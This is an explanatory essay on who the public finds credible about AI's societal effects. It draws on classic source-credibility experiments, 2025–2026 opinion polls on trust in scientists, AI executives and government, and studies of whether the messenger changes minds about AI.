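# Corporate AI hype and public credibility: who is believed about AI's effects on society

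## What makes someone credible on AI?

Company leaders, researchers, politicians and clergy make conflicting public claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to society. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to its rival Anthropic, left the industry with a warning reported in The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI firms to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The same month, President Donald Trump called concerns over AI safety a "HOAX", and Pope Leo XIV told reporters that the experts' warnings were not "fake news", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"*.

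Most people who heard all four claims could not check any of them. The evidence on whether AI systems could escape human control is technical, AI companies hold much of it, and the most important part concerns events that have not happened. But people can still judge whether a speaker is likely to know the answer and would tell them.

Those two questions match the two parts of *credibility*, or how believable an audience finds a speaker. *Perceived expertise* is the audience's belief that the speaker is able to know the truth. *Perceived trustworthiness* is its belief that the speaker is willing to tell the truth and means well. Amodei runs a company that builds some of the most capable models, so most listeners will probably grant that he knows what they can do, but some of them will wonder what he gains by saying it. Listeners are more likely to doubt Leo's expertise, since few people would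 consult a pope about neural networks, and he himself pointed to the specialists.

Both parts of credibility are judgments the listener makes, whereas *reliability* is how often a speaker is right, whatever the audience thinks. An engineer who wrote down twenty forecasts about AI in 2022 and got sixteen right is reliable on that kind of question, but she has little or no credibility if nobody has heard of her.

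*Hype* means claims about a technology's power or benefits that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. A start-up that promises investors an AI doctor because its model passed a medical exam is hyping, since exam questions supply the sorted facts that a doctor has to work out from a patient. The promise is hype even if it later comes true, because the company didn't have the evidence when it made it. A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that gives some considerations more weight than others. According to Lotz, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that the panic over AI was a way for the cybersecurity sector to generate business. A listener who accepts that frame will think about who profits before thinking about whether the systems are safe. An *elite cue* is a signal from a prominent person or party that people use as a shortcut to an opinion. Trump's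 one word can be such a cue for a supporter who has never thought about AI safety.

### The same article under two names

To measure how much the speaker matters, a researcher has to keep the text the same and change the name attached to it. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, did this with a history class at Yale. The students first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey, which included questions about how trustworthy they found a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, one of the experimenters came as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four short articles on controversies of the time.

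One article was about whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed at the end to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In the earlier survey, 93.7% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had said the same of *Pravda*. Every article had a "yes" version and a "no" version that used essentially the same facts, so that either source could plausibly have signed either one.

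The table gives the percentage of readers who were closer to the article's conclusion than before they read it, minus the percentage who were further away.

| Question (trusted source; distrusted source) | Trusted, at once | Trusted, four weeks later | Distrusted, at once | Distrusted, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build an atomic submarine now? (Oppenheimer; *Pravda*) | 36.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 13.9 |
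| Should shops sell antihistamines without prescription? (a medical journal; a pictorial magazine) | 22.6 | 16.1 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? (a planning bulletin; an anti-labour columnist) | 22.9 | 11.4 | −3.8 | 11.5 |
| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? (*Fortune*; a film-gossip columnist) | 12.9 | 3.2 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| All four | 23.0 | 12.3 | 6.6 | 13.9 |

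Students were about 16 percentage points more likely to be persuaded immediately after reading an article if it carried a trusted name. The exception was the topic of cinemas, on which the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*. Students still learned from sources they distrusted, taking in what *Pravda* said about submarines without believing it. They correctly answered 84.0% of factual quiz questions immediately after reading trusted sources and 81.5% after distrusted ones, a difference well within chance.

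The students' existing views also affected how they read the articles, as did the name of the source. They judged the conclusion justified by the facts in 71.7% of cases when a trusted source agreed with them, and in 36.7% when a distrusted source disagreed with them, although the articles were the same.

This experiment is small for how heavily later writers have relied on it. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and Oppenheimer's 36% is a net gain of nine readers out of 25. Hovland and Weiss point out that the students were also a captive audience. Outside an experiment, people who distrust a newspaper can usually choose not to read it.

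### The sleeper effect

After four weeks the gap had closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4. Hovland and two colleagues had seen something similar in research for the US Army, where a propaganda film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed rise the *sleeper effect* and guessed that people remember the argument but forget who made it. The Yale data fit that guess only loosely, because more than half of the students could still name the distrusted source a month later. Hovland and Weiss therefore settled on a milder explanation, that people remember the argument but no longer think of its source when they recall it.

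The sleeper effect, the idea that a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time, appeared in textbooks well before there was good evidence for it. In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) ran seven versions of the experiment with 656 people, using arguments against penicillin and routine medical check-ups and in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. Some participants were told that the speaker was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine; in later versions, the experimenters warned participants that the content might not be factual. Ten to fourteen days later, the distrusted messages had become no more persuasive, although the seven experiments together had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on a 15-point scale. Gillig and Greenwald also reviewed the older studies and found that none had shown a statistically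 significant rise for a distrusted source. In those studies, messages from trusted sources had become less persuasive, which made the distrusted ones look better by comparison.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, reliably produced the sleeper effect, in which a doubted message becomes more persuasive over time. Over a long series of experiments, they did this mostly by having people note the arguments first and learn only afterwards that they should doubt the message. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, then pooled 72 sets of data, measuring change in standard deviations so that they could compare different opinion scales. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 to 0.23 over time. Agreement with messages that came with a reason for doubt rose by 0.08, but opinions rose as much among people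 who had read no message, so on average there was no sleeper effect. An effect of about 0.25 did appear when people learned of the problem after the arguments and had the motive and ability to think them through.

The 1951 finding that a trusted source's advantage fades is less famous but better supported than the finding that a distrusted source's message can become more persuasive over time. The second effect depends on conditions that news about AI seldom meets. Readers of ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) learn who is speaking from the first two words, before they see any argument. If they distrust AI executives, the older experiments give little reason to expect them to change their minds months later.

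One recent result does not fit easily with this. In five experiments in China, which Petrova (2025) describes in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues put words such as "Shocking!" in front of health headlines. Readers at first believed these headlines less than plain ones, but came to believe them more after two weeks or, in one experiment, 54 days. The reason for doubt came before the claim, and reminding readers of it did not reverse the later rise in belief. Perhaps doubt raised by a lurid word fades in a way that doubt about a named and disliked speaker does not. The claims were all true and about health, so alarming headlines about AI may not have the same effect.

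### What people look for in a speaker

The experiment cannot show whether Oppenheimer was more persuasive than *Pravda* because of his expertise or his perceived honesty. He knew more physics than the newspaper's editors, and American students in 1951 also thought him far more honest. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper from management research, separates these qualities. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. In this model, that willingness depends partly on how readily a person trusts others in general, and partly on three beliefs about the other party. *Ability* is the skill to do the thing in question. *Benevolence* is goodwill towards you in particular, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity*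 is adherence to principles you find acceptable, which people judge by things such as whether the other party's actions match their words.

Ability is close to what researchers in this field call perceived expertise, and in the model it applies to a particular domain. Someone who knows how to train a large model doesn't necessarily know what will happen to wages, though the same person is often asked about both. Benevolence and integrity together make up perceived trustworthiness, but they are distinct. An AI company could keep every promise it made without caring about the public, while a founder who cared a great deal might break promises whenever the cause seemed to require it. Persuading someone who doubts the company's benevolence therefore takes different evidence from persuading someone who doubts the founder's integrity.

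Mayer and colleagues were writing about people who deal with each other over time, such as an employee and a manager. They expected integrity to matter most early on, because a newcomer can learn a person's reputation from others, while signs of personal goodwill take longer to gather. Almost everyone who listens to Amodei or Coxon will stay at that early stage.

People also judge strangers by stereotype, and a speaker's job title is among the first things a news report gives. Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences about science topics*, asked adults online to rate common American jobs on competence and on warmth, meaning friendliness and good intent. Respondents saw scientists as highly competent but rather cold, a result SciComm Bites covered in *Scientists Are Respected but Not Trusted*. Teachers and nurses scored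 highest on warmth, according to ZME Science (2014). Chief executives, engineers and researchers fell into the same competent but cold group as scientists and lawyers. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic and the executive who runs it would therefore start with much the same disadvantage in perceived warmth.

"Not trusted" is too strong, though. Fiske and Dupree asked participants how American society sees each job, so the answers describe a stereotype that the participants may not have shared. A person can also seem cold without seeming dishonest. A second poll, on climate scientists, found little distrust overall. Where respondents were suspicious, they thought the scientists might be after research funding. The sample was slightly more educated and more liberal than the country, as Live Science's *Americans Respect (But Don't Always Trust) Scientists* notes, so the poll may overstate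 trust in the scientists.

### Trust, persuasion and truth

Whom people trust, who changes their minds and who is right are separate questions, and evidence on one is weak evidence on the others. Surveys measure *stated trust*, the trust that people report when asked. Measuring persuasion takes an experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, which attributes the same message to different sources. The difference in persuasion between the sources is the *messenger effect*. Neither method can establish who is right, which requires comparing a speaker's past claims with what happened or examining the argument itself.

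In the Yale experiment, being trusted, persuading readers and being right did not always go together. Only 21.2% of the class called the gossip columnist trustworthy, compared with 89.2% for *Fortune*, yet she persuaded at least as many readers. Agreement with the distrusted sources rose over a month, although the students' ratings of those sources did not change significantly. The experimenters also put Oppenheimer's name under two opposing articles, one saying that an atomic submarine was feasible and one saying that it was not, and counted a reader persuaded by either as a success for the source. The US Navy began building the *Nautilus* in 1952 and ran it on nuclear power in January 1955, so any student who believed the "no" article because it carried the name of the most trusted physicist on the list was wrong.

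## Whom do people say they trust on AI?

Three pollsters who measured trust on AI in late 2025 and 2026 asked about scientists, academics or "independent experts", and each found that people trusted them more than any other group. Heads of AI companies usually rank near the bottom, but whether people trust companies more or less than the government depends on the question's wording.

The American polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,501 US adults online between 27 and 30 May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum for officials, companies and journalists who deal with AI. The network published the results in *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). 54% of respondents trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. The figures were 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress, apparently on the same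 basis. The network reported trust in the chief executives of AI companies differently, with 13% of respondents trusting them "a lot" and 34% "not at all".

The 13% is not directly comparable with the 54% because it leaves out respondents who trust the executives "some". Another 53% of respondents gave an answer between "a lot" and "not at all" or had no opinion. If 30 of those 53 points were "some", 43% would trust the executives at least "some", a higher share than for either Congress or the state governments.

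Better evidence that companies rank last comes from a YouGov survey paid for by Anthropic (2026), an AI company with no obvious reason to want that result. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from 1 November to 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

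The word "independent" may have raised trust in the scientists. Both pollsters compared independent experts with people who sell AI or run for office, so some respondents perhaps trusted the experts as much for having no stake as for their knowledge. The job stereotypes that Fiske and Dupree measured would not predict this gap in trust, since scientists and chief executives fell into the same group.

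Academics also come first when the adjective is left out, and in a wider set of countries. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports a survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Africa, by CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for public relations departments. CARMA asked "When forming your opinion about AI, whose voices do you trust?" and listed seven groups: chief executives, academics, regulators, campaign groups and think tanks, online creators, unions and journalists. Respondents trusted academics most and chief executives among the least, while almost half trusted journalists. CARMA also examined 6,006 news articles from the first half of 2026, in which chief executives made up 30% of the leading commentators and academics 14%.

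### Nine names and no "not sure"

In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. The question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026). *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35%. Sam Altman of OpenAI got 31%, Elon Musk 30%, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta 29%, Sundar Pichai of Google 26% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 24%. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp, the chairman and chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, came last with 21% and 19%. The poll came before Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so it can't show whether that call raised trust in him.

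Karp's 19% "trust" and 81% "don't trust" add up to 100%, as do the figures for Thiel, Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman, so none of the results show anyone as undecided. In January 2026, Morning Consult polled 1,801 people for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. This poll asked for overall opinions and offered "don't know" as an answer. For Altman, 44% chose it, while 26% had a favourable view of him and 30% an unfavourable one. For Zuckerberg, whom the public has known for much longer, 18% had no opinion.

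The two polls differ in age range and wording, so their results aren't directly comparable. But someone who has never heard of Amodei and has to choose will probably choose "don't trust". That could matter a good deal for him, because *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) found from Morning Consult's daily tracking that 73% of Americans had no opinion of his company this spring. Obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because Musk and Zuckerberg are well known and about 70% of these young adults said they did not trust them.

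### Trusted to do what?

Laughlin also reports a separate survey, from 6 May 2026, in which Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults which of 16 groups they trust to *use* AI responsibly. He scores each group by subtracting the percentage who distrust it from the percentage who trust it. Respondents gave themselves +16, their families +7 and their friends +5, and every institution scored below zero. AI companies got −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28, the lowest score of all. In Anthropic's survey, the federal government was five points ahead of the AI companies.

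These results can be consistent. Someone may think an AI company knows how to handle its own product and a government department would handle it badly, but still not want the company to decide how the technology develops. In the terms of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model of trust, the first judgment depends more on ability, and the second more on benevolence and integrity.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. The question, from Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), was "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" It covers businesses in general, including supermarkets and insurers that use chatbots, so the results don't measure trust in AI developers such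 as OpenAI or Google specifically.

Americans also have little trust in their government to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 67% did not trust it to do so, and 59% distrusted companies, as reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the comparison, while 81% do in Singapore. Even so, 68% of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

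The effect of wording is clearest when the same people answer two versions of a question. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults whom they trusted more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. The next question asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety in general. The government got 49%, AI companies 15% and "not sure" 35%. Nearly all the people who left the undecided group seem to have chosen the government, although the option for companies included the argument that they understand the technology better than regulators.

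Few of these questions ask whether a speaker tells the truth, which is the part of trust that matters most to someone hearing a warning. CARMA's question about "voices" comes closest. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans on 13 November 2026 about the leaders of major AI companies but named no task, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether "trustworthy" meant honest, competent or well-intentioned. In Laughlin's May survey, 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally "credible and trustworthy", which Laughlin calls a red flag. But only 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run these companies, so at least 60% endorsed neither statement.

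The table gives the main results. Unless it says otherwise, the figures are percentages of US adults who expressed trust.

| Survey | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Making decisions about AI | Independent scientists 54, general public 47, state governments 41, Congress 36; AI chief executives 13 ("a lot" only) |
| Washington AI Network, May 2026 | Whose judgment to trust more on AI regulation | Own member of Congress 34, AI chief executive 26, not sure 40 |
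| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 (ages 16+) | Making decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43, federal government 20, international bodies 20, state and local government 19, AI companies 15 |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Using AI responsibly (trust minus distrust) | Yourself +16, AI companies −14, news organisations −22, federal government −28 |
| Gallup, 2026 | Using AI responsibly | Businesses 27 ("a lot" or "some") |
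| TechSpot, Aug 2026 (ages 18–34) | Acting responsibly on AI | Nadella 35, Altman 31, Musk 30, Zuckerberg 29, Pichai 26, Amodei 24, Thiel 21, Karp 19 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Determining whether an Anthropic model is safe | US government 30, Anthropic 14, not familiar enough 56 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Having the final say in safety disputes | Government 49, AI companies 15, not sure 35 |
| Sanchis, 2026 (19 countries) | Voices to trust when forming an opinion | Academics highest, journalists almost half, chief executives among the lowest |

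Two rows in the table come from surveys only three weeks apart that compared government with industry. In May, Congress led the chief executive by eight points, and in June the government led the companies by 34. One likely reason for the larger gap in June is that the May question was about a politician's judgment, while the June question was about who should have authority. Someone can think their member of Congress knows little about AI and still believe elected government should have final authority over it.

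An industry's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Laughlin puts AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories of brands, close to cryptocurrency and sports betting. Verasight compared only eight industries, and 37% of its respondents thought AI companies did more harm than good, compared with 51% for social media companies, 60% for casinos and 75% for tobacco companies. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. These are ratings of popularity, and a disliked firm can still be an accurate source on its own product.

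### Heavy users and everyone else

When Americans had to choose between an AI company's chief executive and their own member of Congress on regulation, 34% chose the member of Congress and 26% the executive, according to the Washington AI Network's results. Among the 18% who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the executive and 34% the member of Congress.

Heavy users chose Congress exactly as often as the public did, so their preference for the executive does not indicate a switch of loyalty from Congress to the industry. The executive's extra 18 points among heavy users match a fall in "not sure" from 40% to 22%. Without the heavy users, the remaining adults divide roughly 34% for Congress and 22% for the executive, with 44% unsure. The sample included only about 270 heavy users, so the margin of error on their ten-point preference is also about ten points.

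Heavy users are more likely to have an opinion in other surveys too. In the Annenberg survey, 15% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure what effect it would have on the country, compared with 5% of heavy users. Laughlin found that "don't know" was about 20 percentage points more common among non-users for any given AI brand. Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults, but daily users got 49% of the answers right, compared with 48% for the whole sample and about 50% expected from guessing.

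Heavy users view both AI and the industry more favorably. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of them expected AI's effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 9% of non-users. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an 18 August poll of 1,000 adults in which 29% of daily users wanted a coalition of technology leaders to monitor AI safety, compared with 18% of the public.

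Even so, 63% of heavy users in the Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users. Just Capital found that 78% of daily users supported pausing or slowing development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully, compared with 72% of all adults. In Anthropic's survey, however, people who used AI daily both at work and at home were markedly less inclined to favour slowing down. That group is much smaller, about 6% of Americans, and Anthropic surveyed it nine months before Just Capital's survey. Just Capital's question also gave a reason for the pause, which may have increased support among people who wouldn't otherwise favour one.

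These findings can't show that using AI makes people trust the companies behind it. People who already trust the companies may be more willing to use their products, or something else may explain both. Anthropic's heaviest users were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Ratings also differed by income in Laughlin's survey, where people earning $100,000 or more gave AI companies a net score of +11 and those earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

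The Annenberg researchers interviewed mostly the same people in February–March and again in June–July. Their figures suggest another way the gap could arise. Between the two rounds, the share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34%, and the share of non-users rose from 16% to 21%. The remaining heavy users were more positive about AI than the earlier group (29% against 23%), and the non-users were more negative (54% against 46%), while the views of the public as a whole hardly changed. This pattern would appear if people who came to dislike AI stopped using it. The shifts are small enough for chance to explain some of them, but a gap can widen without AI use changing anyone's opinion.

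Trends over time don't support a simple effect of use on trust either. Laughlin reports that chatbot use rose from 31% of Americans in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, yet average net trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then fell by almost a third. Other events in those months, including layoffs that companies blamed on AI, may also have affected trust. To isolate the effect of use, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people access to AI and compare their trust with that of people without access. A weaker substitute would be to compare workers who are required to use AI with similar workers who have a choice. Many workers could be studied this way, since 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI.

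### Saying and doing

People also rely on sources they don't say they trust, so asking only about trust can understate how much they rely on AI. In the Washington AI Network's survey, only 16% of adults trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information. But 28% had used a chatbot in the past week to look up a symptom or a medicine, and about a quarter had acted on an AI answer without checking it elsewhere.

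Stated trust is also usually a judgment about a person or group, while a listener has to judge a particular claim. The 54% trust figure for scientists doesn't help a listener choose between two scientists who disagree about AI. A listener can also believe a claim from someone they would never put in charge. In May 2026 the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies showed respondents a warning from Musk about the danger of AI. Its *Focus Poll* (2026) found that the warning resonated with many of them, although a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. A survey that asked only whether they trusted him to manage the risk would have missed their response to the warning.

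## Does the messenger change minds?

The messenger usually does change minds, but less than surveys of trust suggest. Decades of experiments on other topics show that people agree somewhat more with a message when it comes from a credible speaker. Very few experiments have tested this with messages about AI. In the most informative one, changing the message had a large effect, but changing the speaker had almost none.

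### Same words, different speaker

Messenger effects are hard to observe in ordinary life because speakers say different things and listeners choose whom to follow. Suppose people who read Amodei's essays worry more about AI than people who watch Huang's interviews. The content of the essays may have worried them, or they may have been worried already and sought the essays out. An experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, with different names on the same text, rules out both explanations if readers are assigned to the versions at random. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, politics and earlier opinions, so a difference in their later opinions that is too big to be due to chance must come from the name.

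Some studies of AI warnings don't separate the messenger's effect from the message's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion on existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if developers go ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. But everyone heard the same speakers, and other speakers making the same arguments might have had as much effect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner or a journalist at *WIRED*. But each passage made a different argument, so if Russell's readers changed their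 views most, either his reputation or his argument could be the reason.

Even a well-designed experiment is hard to interpret when it uses a famous name. Musk is an engineer, a billionaire, a competitor of OpenAI and a political figure, and a test that uses his name measures the effects of all of these at once. *When Do Sources Persuade?* describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers invented a news outlet, tried to change how credible participants found it, and separately varied the political slant of its editorials. This isolates credibility much better than comparing two real newspapers would. However, participants have no long-held feelings about an invented outlet, and such feelings may explain most of how people respond to someone like Musk.

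### The usual size of the effect

Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, pooled experiments from psychology, marketing and communication research on how the speaker affects persuasion. In studies with significant findings, differences between speakers explained 9% of the variance in persuasion on average. Where experiments compared an expert with a non-expert, the figure was 16%.

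Explained variance is the share of the variation in people's opinions that can be predicted from which speaker they heard. A share of 9% corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 (0.3² = 0.09). With two groups of equal size, a correlation of r puts the group averages 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart, which here is 0.63. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the better source agrees more strongly than about 74% of those who heard the worse one, compared with 50% if the messenger had no effect. For expertise, the gap is 0.87 standard deviations and the figure is 81%.

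These effects are substantial but probably overestimated, because an average over significant findings leaves out experiments in which the speaker made no detectable difference. Adding one experiment with zero effect for every one that Wilson and Sherrell counted would lower the average from 9% to 4.5%. The contrast between an expert and a non-expert is also sharper than most contrasts between speakers in the AI debate. Amodei, Coxon and a professor of computer science disagree about a good deal, but few listeners would consider any of them a non-expert.

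Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of this research and also found that the more credible source usually persuaded people more. Under some conditions, though, high credibility made a source less persuasive, and the result depended on the message, the channel and the audience as well as the speaker. So no single estimate of the effect can be carried over from topics like antihistamines or steel shortages to AI.

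### When listeners weigh the argument

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the speaker matters much less when an issue affects listeners personally. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies. Each student then heard a recording, always in the same man's voice, that called for a compulsory exam in the final year.

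The experimenters varied three things. Students believed that the report behind the recording came either from a class at a local high school or from a national commission led by a Princeton professor. They heard either strong arguments, with statistics from other universities, or weak ones, such as the story of a friend who had taken a similar exam and now had a prestigious academic job. They also learned that the change might come either the following year or in ten years, long after they would have left.

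Students who would never sit the exam agreed significantly more with the commission than with the high school class. Among those who might have to sit it, the source made no significant difference, and the quality of the arguments mattered more. Students also rated how qualified the speaker was on a scale from 1 to 11. The commission scored 6.8 and the high school class 5.7, while speakers with strong arguments scored 7.6 and those with weak arguments 4.9. The strength of the arguments therefore affected students' view of the speaker's expertise more than the source did.

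Chaiken (1980) had found something similar. People with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unlikeable one, while people with more at stake were slightly more persuaded by the unlikeable speaker's five. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener can count arguments without thinking about them, so every recording in their own experiment contained eight arguments.

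Kumkale and colleagues narrowed the rule in a later meta-analysis of experiments that measured opinions at least twice after the message. They found that listeners' ability and motivation to think changed the source's effect only when listeners had no earlier opinion and could not form one from the message itself. In those cases, the source's influence faded quickly.

If this holds for AI, the speaker should matter most on questions the public knows least about. One such question is whether a particular Anthropic model is safe, which most of Verasight's respondents felt too unfamiliar with to pick a judge. The speaker's title should matter less to a programmer who hears that AI will take programmers' jobs, because the programmer has a reason to examine the argument and some means of doing so.

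### A scientist or a news article

The best test on AI comes from Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), three economists at Canadian universities. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* reports their experiment with 2,142 Americans from an online panel. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups of about 430. A control group read nothing. The others read a paragraph of either good or bad news about AI and the environment, from either a scientist or a news outlet.

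The good news was that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The bad news was that using AI in every Google search would consume as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Each message changed by only a few words depending on the speaker. For example, readers of the bad news learned of it from "an analysis recently published by a scientist" or from "a recent news article".

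The table gives the difference between each group and the control group, in points on scales from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Good news, scientist | Good news, news outlet | Bad news, scientist | Bad news, news outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
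| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |
| Plans to use chatbots more | −1.8 | +0.8 | −9.4 | −9.2 |

On the environment, readers of good and bad news ended up about 50 points apart, while the scientist and the news outlet never differed by more than about two. Bad news raised support for stricter rules by 7.6 points when it came from scientists and by 3.3 when it came from the outlet, but that difference is well within chance, and with good news the outlet moved readers more. Brodeur and colleagues found a significant messenger effect on only one outcome, the wish for an AI-enabled fridge, where good news from scientists did nine points better than good news from the outlet. They measured 14 outcomes under two messages, and one or two of those 28 comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance.

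This is striking because the same people had said beforehand how much they trusted information from each source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the control group gave scientists 74 and the news media 47. If people were persuaded roughly in proportion to their stated trust, the scientist should have been much more persuasive. The Missouri experiment would also lead us to expect the speaker to matter here, because AI's electricity use is a remote issue for most people.

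The result is still weaker evidence against messenger effects than it seems. Readers may have missed the few words of attribution. Those who saw the news version may also have guessed that a journalist had not calculated the energy demand of American buildings without help, and so credited scientists anyway. Neither source was named or pictured, and neither had anything to gain. Hovland and Weiss's contrast between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* was far sharper. The 50-point effect of the message is large partly because good and bad news are opposites, whereas a scientist and an outlet that reports science are similar sources.

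Brodeur and colleagues aimed for groups large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of them, which is roughly 11 points on the environment question. They would almost certainly have noticed an effect as large as Wilson and Sherrell's average, but could easily have missed one of five points. They had also planned to check whether people who trust scientists more respond more to them, which would be the best test of whether trust matters here, but left that for later work.

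They departed from their plan in one respect, loosening a rule for excluding inattentive participants because the groups failed the attention question at different rates. Under the original rule they would have dropped another 111 people, with generally similar results. The finding agrees with an earlier experiment they cite, in which Hafner and colleagues promoted home heating technology through four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. The wording made a difference in that experiment, but the messenger again did not.

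### How few experiments there are

Very few published experiments give people the same claim about AI from different speakers, although researchers have run experiments on the pope and climate change, on party cues and on speakers who argue against their own interest. Apart from Brodeur and colleagues' work, the closest is documented in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026). In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about either a visible or an invisible risk from AI. The post came from scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI.

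This design compares responses to the same warning from a company and from a scientist, the comparison that matters most in the current dispute. The June 2026 release contains the raw data and a codebook but no findings. With 12 groups of about 53 people each, the experiment can reliably detect only fairly large differences between any two groups. It mainly measures trust in AI and in science, fear of AI and the credibility of the post, so the results will show more about how people feel after a warning than about what they want done.

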